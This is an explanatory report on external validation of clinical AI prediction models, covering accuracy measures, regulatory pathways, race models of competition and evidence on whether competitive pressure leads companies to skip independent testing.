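# Does commercial competition lead clinical AI companies to skip external validation?

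## What is external validation, and does the law require it?

External validation means testing a finished prediction model on patients from places or times not used to build it, ideally by people independent of the developer. Companies now sell many medical prediction models as software that looks for fractures and tumors on scans, monitors heart rhythms or uses a patient's record to estimate the risk of deterioration. Much of this software relies on machine learning, in which a computer derives its rules from past cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices it has authorized. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorizations on that list between September 1995 and June 2026, including 335 in 2025.

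Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call external validation "important but often neglected". Competition is one possible reason, since a company that stops to test may lose customers to one that does not. Another is that nobody requires companies to do it. How much the second reason explains depends on what regulators require, and their requirements are hard to follow without knowing some terms.

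### Kinds of test

Internal validation means testing a model on held-back data from the same source as its training data. A company with the records of 10,000 patients from one hospital might train the model on 7,000 of them and test it on the other 3,000. This can reveal overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its training cases, but little else, because both groups of patients had the same machines and doctors. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3*, a paper on prognosis research, calls the method weak because the two groups differ in time and place only by chance. Gathering data from many hospitals does not help if the developer pools the records and splits them at random, since every hospital then appears on both sides of the split. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of tools that predict difficult gallbladder operations,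 counts such studies as internal for that reason.

External validation comes in weaker and stronger forms. Temporal validation tests the model at the same hospital in a different period. Geographical validation tests it at other hospitals or in other countries, and domain validation tests it on a different kind of patient, such as children if the model was developed on adults. According to *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, the test is stronger the more the new patients differ from the original ones. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* rates temporal validation as weak.

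Whether a study is prospective is separate from whether it is external. A prospective study enrols patients and fixes its measurements before the results are known, while a retrospective study uses existing records. A hospital can test its own model prospectively, and an outside team can test a model it didn't develop on ten-year-old records. Prospective studies cost more, but the data arrive as they do in practice, late and with gaps, and nobody can choose the cases after seeing the outcomes.

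"Clinical validation" is looser than any of these terms. It covers any test of a product on real patient data, and studies count it differently. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) uses FDA summaries to sort products into "none", "retrospective dataset" and "prospective trial". Its figures therefore count a product as clinically validated even if it was tested only on previously collected patient data.

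### Measures of accuracy

The most common measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Some papers call it the c-statistic.

An AUC describes how well a model ranks patients, but a nurse sees only an alarm or no alarm. Somebody has to choose the score that triggers the alarm, and after that other measures matter more. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it doesn't flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which is what a doctor answering the alarm wants to know.

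Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. For example, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity could be run on 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals.

| | Hospital where 20% have the condition | Hospital where 5% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 50 |
| True alarms (80% of those) | 160 | 40 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 10 |
| Patients without the condition | 800 | 950 |
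| False alarms (10% of those) | 80 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 160 of 240, or 67% | 40 of 135, or 30% |

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The software is identical in both columns, yet two in three alarms are right in the first hospital and fewer than one in three in the second. Real hospitals also differ in how common a disease is among their patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumors at 17 centers in seven countries, where 26% of patients at cancer centers had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% elsewhere. At those rates, the tool in the table would have positive predictive values of about 74% and 47%. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that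 sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the tool moves to a new hospital.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates that occur. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk each, about ten of them should have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its AUC, a measure of ranking, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, but its predicted death rate moved further from the real one. It predicted 5.6% at the start, when 4.1% of patients died, and 7.6% by the end, when 2.8% died. Such errors matter when doctors act above a fixed level of risk. If they biopsy everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, a model that overstates risk sends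 many people for unnecessary biopsies.

The AUC also depends on what the tester counts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of a sepsis model sold by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers calculated the AUC in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. It was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction the model made.

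### Why a model does well at home and badly elsewhere

Some of the loss comes from differences between patients. A model developed at a large referral hospital is fitted to people sick enough to be sent there, so its estimates may be wrong for the people a regional hospital sees. Even a sound model has more trouble telling patients apart when they resemble one another, because their risk scores are closer together. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the drop reflected a more uniform group of patients and is little evidence against the models.

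Equipment can mislead a model even more, and an internal test can miss the problem completely. In another example, researchers trained a network on X-rays from several sites to find hip fractures, then tested it on a random share of the same collection. It reached an AUC of 0.78. When they compared fracture cases with non-fracture cases of similar age, sex, weight, pain and history of falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on hospital details such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. If staff send patients with suspected fractures to one particular machine, a network can use traces of that machine in the image as a clue, which works as long as the test patients come from the same hospitals.

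Record-keeping varies as much as hardware does. Hospitals order blood tests at different times and define conditions differently. A review of models for delirium, also cited by Van Calster and colleagues, covered 27 studies. These diagnosed delirium by many methods, from formal questionnaires to a nurse's observation, and checked patients from once to several times a day. A model fitted to imprecise measurements can even do worse at a new site because that site measures more carefully.

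The labels, or "right answers" from which a model learns, can also be wrong. Developers often take them from billing codes because every hospital has them. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* describes the problems with this. Coders usually assign the codes after discharge, for reimbursement, and the codes do not show when the doctor made the diagnosis. Some conditions go uncoded and others are coded too readily. Suppose that one hospital codes sepsis freely and another sparingly. A model built at the first learns to find patients whom that hospital's coders would call septic. An internal test uses the same coders' labels, so the model scores well for reproducing their errors. The errors become apparent only when somebody uses another hospital's codes or checks the diagnoses against the patients' charts. Expert labels are better but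 still imperfect. In a study Van Calster and colleagues cite, seven radiologists judged 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on 52.

Billing codes cause even more harm when used as inputs. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used data from 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital to build models that predicted death in hospital using only the codes from the same stay. The models reached AUCs of about 0.97, higher than published models that had far more information. Among the strongest predictors were the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Doctors could not use these predictions during the stay, because the codes become final only after the patient has gone home or died. Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 92 published studies that predicted events within a single stay, all using public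 databases from the same source. They found that 37 (40%) had used these codes as inputs, although the databases' documentation warns against it. These were research papers, so the 40% can't be applied to commercial products, but the findings show how easily a mistake can produce a very high internal score.

A subtler leak comes from clinicians' decisions, because doctors order tests when they are worried. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the time of day at which a doctor orders a blood test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does, because routine samples are taken in the early morning and worried doctors order tests at other hours too. To measure how much clinicians' decisions can reveal, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions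 using only demographics, details known at admission and first-day charges, without vital signs or test results. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to that of published models with access to the full record.

A model of this kind has two weaknesses. It flags what doctors already suspect, and it depends on local ordering habits that may differ at other hospitals. One way to check is to count only the predictions a model made before doctors acted. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* did this, with mixed results. Excluding predictions made after the order for antibiotics and blood cultures lowered the model's performance little or not at all, depending on the definition of sepsis. Excluding those made after the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, lowered the AUC to 0.75 under one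 common definition. So the problem is real, but its size has to be measured for each model.

Conditions change even at the hospital where a model was developed. Models for acute kidney injury built on US veterans' records from 2003 kept an AUC of about 0.75 through 2012 but overestimated the risk more each year, as the condition became rarer. A model that works can also appear less accurate than it is, because if an alarm leads to treatment that prevents the event, the data will show a false alarm.

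For these reasons, Van Calster and colleagues object to calling any model "validated". They point to a model for death from COVID-19 that researchers tested in 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but a new hospital could expect anything from 0.63 to 0.87. A single external study would have produced one value in that range and given readers little information about performance elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing in many places, a local test before each hospital starts using a model, and monitoring afterwards. No company can ever finish meeting this standard, so it would be unfair to accuse a firm of skipping validation because some hospital remains untested. It is more useful to ask how much testing a product has had, and where.

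### What regulators ask for

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, with some exceptions. AI devices have reached the American market by three routes, in very unequal numbers.

Of the 1,614 authorizations that Alshahrani counted, 1,553 (96.2%) went through 510(k) clearance. The applicant names a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), a draft guidance, describes the comparison. The FDA first asks whether the two devices have the same intended use. If they do, it asks whether they have the same technological characteristics. If those differ, the new device can still pass if the differences raise no different questions of safety and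 effectiveness and it is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared through 510(k), so chains of equivalence can grow long. Alshahrani cites earlier work showing that the chains for many AI devices lead back to devices with no AI.

The evidence a company must submit depends on the 510(k) standard. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* calls this standard comparative, but adds that safety and effectiveness underlie every review. According to the FDA draft, laboratory and other non-clinical data are enough "in many cases", and demanding unnecessary clinical data would conflict with a legal duty to impose the least burden. The draft says clinical data may be needed when the medical use or technology has changed, when adequate laboratory tests are lacking, or when a new risk has been discovered in the predicate. Special rules require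 clinical data for some types of device anyway. These data can come from existing medical records and registries. In one of the draft's examples, image-processing software gains a new feature for a particular organ. If no artificial test object mimics the organ well, the FDA recommends using clinical images, but it mentions neither a prospective study nor hospitals the developer had never used. Lee and colleagues write that 510(k) clearance "does not require prospective human testing". Companies can still do such testing, and the FDA can ask for more evidence.

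A device can count as equivalent to its predicate despite the kinds of differences that make models fail. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* examined AI products for intensive care, 24 of which were cleared through 510(k) in the United States. These typically differed from their predicates in the AI model, the patients or the input data, for instance by adding health records. In a few cases, the predicate was for a different condition, body part or type of image.

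De Novo authorization is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The applicant must show that the general rules for devices, together with any special rules the FDA writes for the new category, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Applicants often submit clinical data, but the law doesn't prescribe a particular study design. The FDA had authorized only 40 AI devices this way by June 2026, but each can serve as a predicate for later devices. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 opened product categories in which the FDA later granted 181 clearances through 510(k).

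Premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, has the strictest requirements. The maker must present clinical studies that give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and a comparison with a predicate is not enough. The Congressional Research Service (2013), which advises the US Congress, describes 510(k) as much cheaper and quicker. The AI list includes 21 premarket approvals. Even on this route, the company normally runs or pays for the studies.

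FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some clinical decision support software, which advises clinicians, from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, a product must not analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or body sensors. It must use medical information, such as diagnoses and test results, to support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. A company that judges its product exempt does not have to file anything with the FDA before selling it, so the agency sees no evidence of its accuracy. Risk scores calculated from the health record are harder to classify, although the FDA guidance, reissued in January 2026,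 treats sepsis alarms as devices.

In the European Union, a manufacturer puts a CE mark on a device to declare that it meets EU law, chiefly the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The regulation places most software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class, and devices above that class need a certificate from a notified body, a private organization that governments appoint to inspect devices. Every device needs a clinical evaluation, which the 510(k) process does not always require. But the evaluation can use published literature or data from an equivalent device, and the regulation generally requires a new clinical investigation only for implants and the highest risk class, with some exceptions for those devices too.

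None of these American or European routes generally requires independent external validation before a product can be sold, so a company that skips it usually breaks no rule.

### Tested, independent, published

Someone who complains that a product "was never validated" may mean that nobody tested it, that only its maker tested it, or that outsiders cannot read the results. People often cite evidence for one of these complaints to support another.

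Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 of the 1,357 AI devices on the FDA's December 2025 list (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Although the title refers to testing, Lunde searched for "publicly available validation signals". A company may have run a study that it never registered, or shown the FDA data that the public summary leaves out. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* used the FDA's summary documents and found prospective testing for 33 of 717 radiology devices (5%), about twice Lunde's share. The two studies cover different sets of devices, so the gap is only a rough sign of how much the count depends on where researchers look. Both shares are very low, but they include only publicly documented testing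 and don't measure how many products have been tested at all.

Independence is harder to judge from public documents. A developer can run an external test at a hospital it has never worked with and still control the test by choosing which patients to exclude, setting the alarm threshold and paying the investigators. A hospital that buys a product may also test it independently on its own patients but share the result only with a committee, so a literature search would not find it. Published results can mislead when the developer decides what to publish. Van Calster and colleagues question some journals' requirement that a paper presenting a new model include an external validation, because it may encourage researchers to report only the one setting where the model did well.

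## Why would competition make a company skip validation, and what else could explain it?

The law rarely requires external validation, so a company's decision to pay for it depends mostly on what the company expects to gain or lose. The argument that competition pushes companies to skip it comes from work on general-purpose AI. One early version is a mathematical model of a race between development teams.

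### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

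A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose that all n teams have chosen the same s and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

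s = µ ÷ (e × n), or 1 if the result is above 1

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%.

How much care teams take also depends on what they know. If each knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. The table applies the formulas for all three cases, with e = 1. A larger µ means that capability counts for more and cutting corners for less.

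| Chance of disaster | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Teams know only their own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Teams know everybody's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

In this model, adding teams usually increases the risk, and the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. But when each team knows only its own capability and µ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk. Only weak teams take safety risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

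The model fits clinical software poorly in some respects. It has a single prize, whereas several companies can sell fracture detectors at once. A disaster in the model also hurts the team that causes it as much as anyone else, while a missed fracture hurts the patient far more than the software company, so a clinical company has less reason to be careful. A bigger problem is that the only drawback of safety in the model is lost speed. A team with no rivals would take every precaution, so only competition can make a team careless. The model leaves out the money a company must spend to validate a hospital product, even when it has no competitors.

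### What holds companies back

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe the ordinary reasons companies make products safe. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous, and a bad reputation reduces sales. Courts can make a company pay for harm, and regulators can fine it. Competition works against these incentives because a company with rivals gains more from moving quickly.

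They ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. If so, the effect of competition depends on how strong these restraints are.

Askell and colleagues expect the restraints to be weaker for AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. Much of the harm also falls on people who didn't buy it, as when a hospital buys software and a patient suffers from its mistake. Companies may also be wrong about their own products. A developer that has seen only an excellent internal AUC may believe that its model needs no further testing, and would skip validation even without pressure from rivals.

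For a race to occur, being first must also bring an advantage. The first company can lock in customers who would find it expensive to switch, and secure scarce data and staff. But later companies can copy its research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer rules. Askell and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that latecomers often do better, and say their analysis covers "more pessimistic scenarios" in which being first is at least moderately valuable.

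### An example with two companies

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two companies sell similar software in a market worth 100, and validation costs each of them 10. If both validate or both skip validation, they split the market evenly. If only one skips, it reaches hospitals sooner and takes 75, leaving 25 for the other. A company that skips also faces an exposure penalty, L, which is the chance of being found out times the resulting loss. A 10% chance of losing 200 makes L equal to 20.

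| What one company earns | Its rival validates | Its rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| It validates | 50 − 10 = 40 | 25 − 10 = 15 |
| It skips | 75 − L | 50 − L |

If the rival validates, the company earns 75 − L by skipping validation and 40 by validating. If the rival skips, the company earns 50 − L by skipping and 15 by validating. In both cases skipping earns more when L is below 35, so the company's best choice doesn't depend on what its rival does. A monopolist has the whole market either way. It earns 90 if it validates and 100 − L if it skips, so it skips only when L is below 10.

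Below 10, companies skip validation with or without a rival, so competition isn't needed to explain it. Between 10 and 35, competition is the cause, because a monopolist would validate but two rivals would not. Above 35, companies validate whether or not they have a rival.

In the middle range, such as at L = 20, both companies skip validation and earn 30 each, though they would have earned 40 each if both had validated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company's best choice leaves both worse off, so an enforceable agreement to validate would help them. At L = 5, they earn 45 each by skipping, so they would have no interest in such an agreement. Only a larger penalty, cheaper validation or a change in what customers want would make them validate.

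The threshold of 35 is the 10 that a company saves by skipping validation plus the 25 it gains in sales. If skipping gained it only 5 in sales, competition would matter only for penalties between 10 and 15. Competition can even make companies more careful than a monopolist. If hospitals preferred validated products, so that the only company to skip ended up with 45 instead of 75, it would skip only when L was below 5.

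The example assumes that L is the same for every company, which may be wrong. A monopolist has more sales to lose in a scandal, but its customers may have nowhere else to go. Rivals may also test each other's products and publicize the faults. A company that had competitors and skipped validation didn't necessarily skip it because of them, since it might have done the same as a monopolist.

### Other explanations

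Five other explanations fit the same basic observation, but they differ in what else they predict.

| Explanation | Why a company would skip | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Testing gives rivals time to take customers | Companies test less in crowded markets than in similar markets with few sellers |
| Weak legal demand | Nobody makes it test | Testing rises when regulators ask for it, even if the number of competitors stays the same |
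| Cost of trials | It can't afford them or can't earn the money back | Rich companies test more than poor ones, and cheap studies of old records far outnumber prospective trials |
| Quality that buyers cannot see | Good results don't win sales | Companies test more when hospitals demand results or run their own comparisons |
| Lock-in to a dominant supplier | Customers will take its product anyway | Suppliers with the least competition test least |
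| Products that change faster than trials finish | The results would describe an old version | Companies test stable products more than ones they update often |

Lock-in is the easiest explanation to tell apart from competition, because it would lead companies to skip validation when they face less competition. A hospital can switch on a model that comes with its record system more easily than it can connect one from another company. Epic sells both the record system and the models, so it has less need to hurry than a start-up does.

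Cost is hard to separate from competition. A start-up that can't afford a trial may be short of money because rivals have pushed prices down. Competition can also lead a company to update its product rapidly. Those updates are a reasonable argument against a trial that lasts years, since the product may change before the trial ends, but a weaker one against a quick test on another hospital's existing records.

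Most AI devices go through 510(k), which supports the legal explanation. Research on other medical devices also suggests that testing requirements matter. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared the United States with the European Union, where testing rules were looser. Testing reduces buyers' uncertainty but makes entering the market slower and more expensive. They found signs that the stricter American rules produced valuable information. In their economic model, US policy was about as good as possible for buyers and sellers combined, while the EU could have gained from more testing. If companies had been doing all the worthwhile tests voluntarily, the EU would have had little to gain from requiring more. The study predates the EU's 2017 regulation, so it doesn't describe the current rules.

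Looser rules and more competition don't always produce worse devices. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studied cases where the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device but not others. The deregulated types gained more new companies and more and better new technology, and prices fell for procedures that used them. In a brief for the Cato Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, Rogers concluded that deregulation "can enhance product safety". But doctors may know less about the faults of a new kind of prediction model than about those of established devices.

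### What competition does to quality in other fields

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a study of scientists who race to publish. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which has standard measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein could use these to measure the quality of the work separately from its importance.

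They analyzed 20,434 structures. They used facts that researchers knew in advance, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how often scientists would cite each structure. They compared promising structures (the 90th percentile) with unpromising ones (the 10th). The promising structures were about 60% more likely to be part of a race between teams. Researchers finished them about two and a half months sooner, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

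Adjusting for protein size, in case important proteins are harder to work on, reduced the quality gap by only about 10%, and a gap remained when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead researcher. They also looked at structural-genomics consortia, publicly funded teams that aim to map many proteins and care less about being first. These teams published papers on only about a fifth of their structures. The quality of their structures also fell as the importance of the protein rose, but less steeply. From this difference, Hill and Stein attributed 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviations to competition, which they consider a conservative estimate.

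One result is less supportive. Structures that had actually been in a race were finished faster than the rest, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein attribute this to poor measurement, since the archive records which teams finished at about the same time but not which ones feared a rival. They therefore compared human proteins, which attract more races because of their medical uses, with proteins from other organisms. The structures of human proteins were lower in quality, which supports an effect of competition provided that human proteins aren't harder to solve for some other reason.

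Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project with some early results. They told some of the biologists that a rival was very unlikely and others that one was very likely. Those told a rival was likely expected to finish in 11 months instead of 17, but their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. Fear of a rival can make people hurry, but it doesn't follow that they drop a whole stage of testing.

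Competition can make people hurry even when losing still brings some reward. In the same field, Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, yet scientists still hurry. Second place is also worth something in a market that several companies share.

Hill and Stein expect similar results in fields where people agree on which projects are valuable, coming second carries a real penalty, and extra time improves the work. Clinical AI probably meets the first condition, since any company can see that hospitals want to catch sepsis or strokes early. The penalty for coming second is less certain. Spending extra time on external validation improves a product only if the company acts on what it learns.

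Drug manufacturing is closer to a commercial market. Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018), in *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, combined recall records with a measure of competition based on an FDA list of approved drugs. Their data covered 939 recalls at 64 firms from 2002 to 2014, according to Roddel (2018), in *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry*, a university news article. Firms that faced more competition had more serious recalls, for faults that can kill or cause reversible harm. They had fewer minor recalls, which are for problems such as small labeling errors and which managers have more say over announcing.

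Ball and colleagues suspect that competition makes managers less willing to report minor faults. If they are right, recall counts understate the faults in competitive markets, and the same could be true of medical software. Generic drugs also resemble 510(k) devices in that their makers show equivalence to an existing product instead of repeating the clinical trials.

But generic drugs compete mainly on price, and their makers can't change the design. Drug Discovery and Development's *Price Competition for Generic Drugs Linked to Increase in Manufacturing-Related Recalls* (2018) quotes one of the researchers, Rachna Shah, on how firms might save money, for example by hiring less experienced staff or servicing machines less often. Such cuts have little to do with getting to market first. The study found only an association, so something else about crowded drug markets could explain the recalls.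 Ball and colleagues also cite research showing that competition improves quality when prices are regulated and has mixed effects when firms set their own.

It isn't clear that being first to market is profitable for medical device companies. Stern (2014), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that among FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007, the first device in a new category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than the next company's device. Earlier studies had found the opposite for drugs. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Formal guidance on what to submit and how the FDA would judge it cut later entrants' approval times by about 40%. In the published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Firms short of money were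 less likely to go first.

Stern measured time under review, which doesn't directly measure how thoroughly anyone tested a device. Still, a company that expects the first entrant to have a harder time with the FDA has a reason to wait. In clinical AI, companies that follow a De Novo device can use it as a predicate. This easier route gives companies less reason to race to be first, but it also lets later entrants reach the market with less evidence.

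### How crowded the clinical AI market is

By one measure, the market is very crowded. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn counted 576 manufacturers behind the 1,430 authorizations on the FDA's list up to the end of 2025. They classed 474 of these manufacturers as start-ups, which held 65% of the authorizations, about two each. Seventy large, established companies held another 27%, between five and six each. Radiology accounted for 614 of the 792 authorizations from 2023 to 2025, which means that many companies are selling to the same departments.

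These numbers don't measure competition directly. A program that detects strokes doesn't compete with one that measures bone age, even though both belong to radiology. The list also has no sales figures, and a new version of an old product can count as another authorization. Lee and Youn's concentration index measures how authorizations divide among medical specialties, not how sales divide among companies.

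Large companies also have an advantage that the count doesn't capture. Radiology accounted for 93% of their authorizations, and Lee and Youn suggest that they add AI to strengthen their sales of imaging equipment. A hospital may take the software from the company that supplied its scanner, much as it might from the supplier of its record system. Start-ups could then face fierce competition while large companies face little. If competition is the main reason companies skip validation, start-ups should test less than large companies with loyal customers. But they should also test less if the main reason is the cost of trials, so that comparison alone can't separate the two explanations. Lee and colleagues' study of recalls, which separates manufacturers by type, has the same problem.

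Regulation may also change how many companies compete. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that rules covering a product's whole life, including monitoring after sale, are raising barriers to entry and concentrating the market. Stricter rules could therefore increase the penalty for skipping validation while also reducing the number of competitors. If testing then improved, it would be hard to know which change caused it.

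### General-purpose AI developers

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI look more like the teams in the race model. There are few leading developers, and public tests let them follow each other's progress. This resembles the case in which everyone's capability is public and the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. A disaster could also harm the developer. But these companies release one model after another, so their race has no obvious end. Askell and colleagues argue that their analysis can still apply to an endless race, as long as being ahead is valuable and no company has a secure lead.

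Some researchers reject the idea that such developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI with general human-level abilities, argues that racing isn't in a developer's interest because it increases the risk of catastrophe, makes opponents more likely to race and may bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect. The argument about catastrophe is weaker for clinical software, since a company can profit from a poor product that harms patients but not the company's managers.

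*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied pairs of people in a simplified race, where they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it built up a private risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers attribute unsafe choices partly to the opponent's behavior, fear of falling behind and habits formed early in the race. However, the groups differed only in their maximum risk. Everyone had an opponent, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

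The leading developers have also accepted some outside scrutiny. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it had made agreements with METR and three other organizations. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

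In the two-company example, a company accepts such scrutiny if it expects a large enough penalty for refusing or thinks customers will reward it. Another possibility is that giving evaluators access demands little of a developer. A company can let outsiders evaluate its models and still release them on schedule, so these agreements don't show that either developer would give up a lead to finish testing. They do give evaluators more independence than they would have in an external test controlled by a clinical company.

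## How many products have been tested outside the developer's own data, and how do they fare?

No regulator publishes a list of the AI products that outsiders have tested. Researchers work mostly from the summaries the FDA posts when it authorizes a device, and their estimates of the share of devices with a prospective study range from 2.5% to 28%. They rarely looked for external validation specifically, so these figures are only a rough guide to it.

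Even the number of products is uncertain. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of changes to the agency's device pages, records an update to the AI device list on September 4, 2026. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a consultancy for drug and device companies, counts 1,614 entries in that version, the same total as Alshahrani's. But the FDA often adds devices to the list long after authorizing them. The September 2026 version includes 807 devices authorized by October 19, 2023, although the list had only 691 entries on that day. A count made that day would therefore have missed about one device in seven.

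The FDA says its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, isn't comprehensive, because the agency finds devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms. The list also excludes software that companies consider exempt from device law, so nobody knows what share of those products has been tested.

### What the American counts found

In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed the FDA's summaries for 130 AI devices authorized from 2015 to 2020. Companies had tested 126 of the devices only on previously collected data, and the summaries for 93 mentioned no test at more than one site.

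Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, did the same for all 903 devices on the list at the end of August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%). The documents for 218 (24.1%) stated that the company had done no such study, and those for the other 180 (19.9%) didn't mention whether it had. Whether a device has a study may matter for safety, since Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies later recalled 7.8% of the devices without one and 2.6% of those with one.

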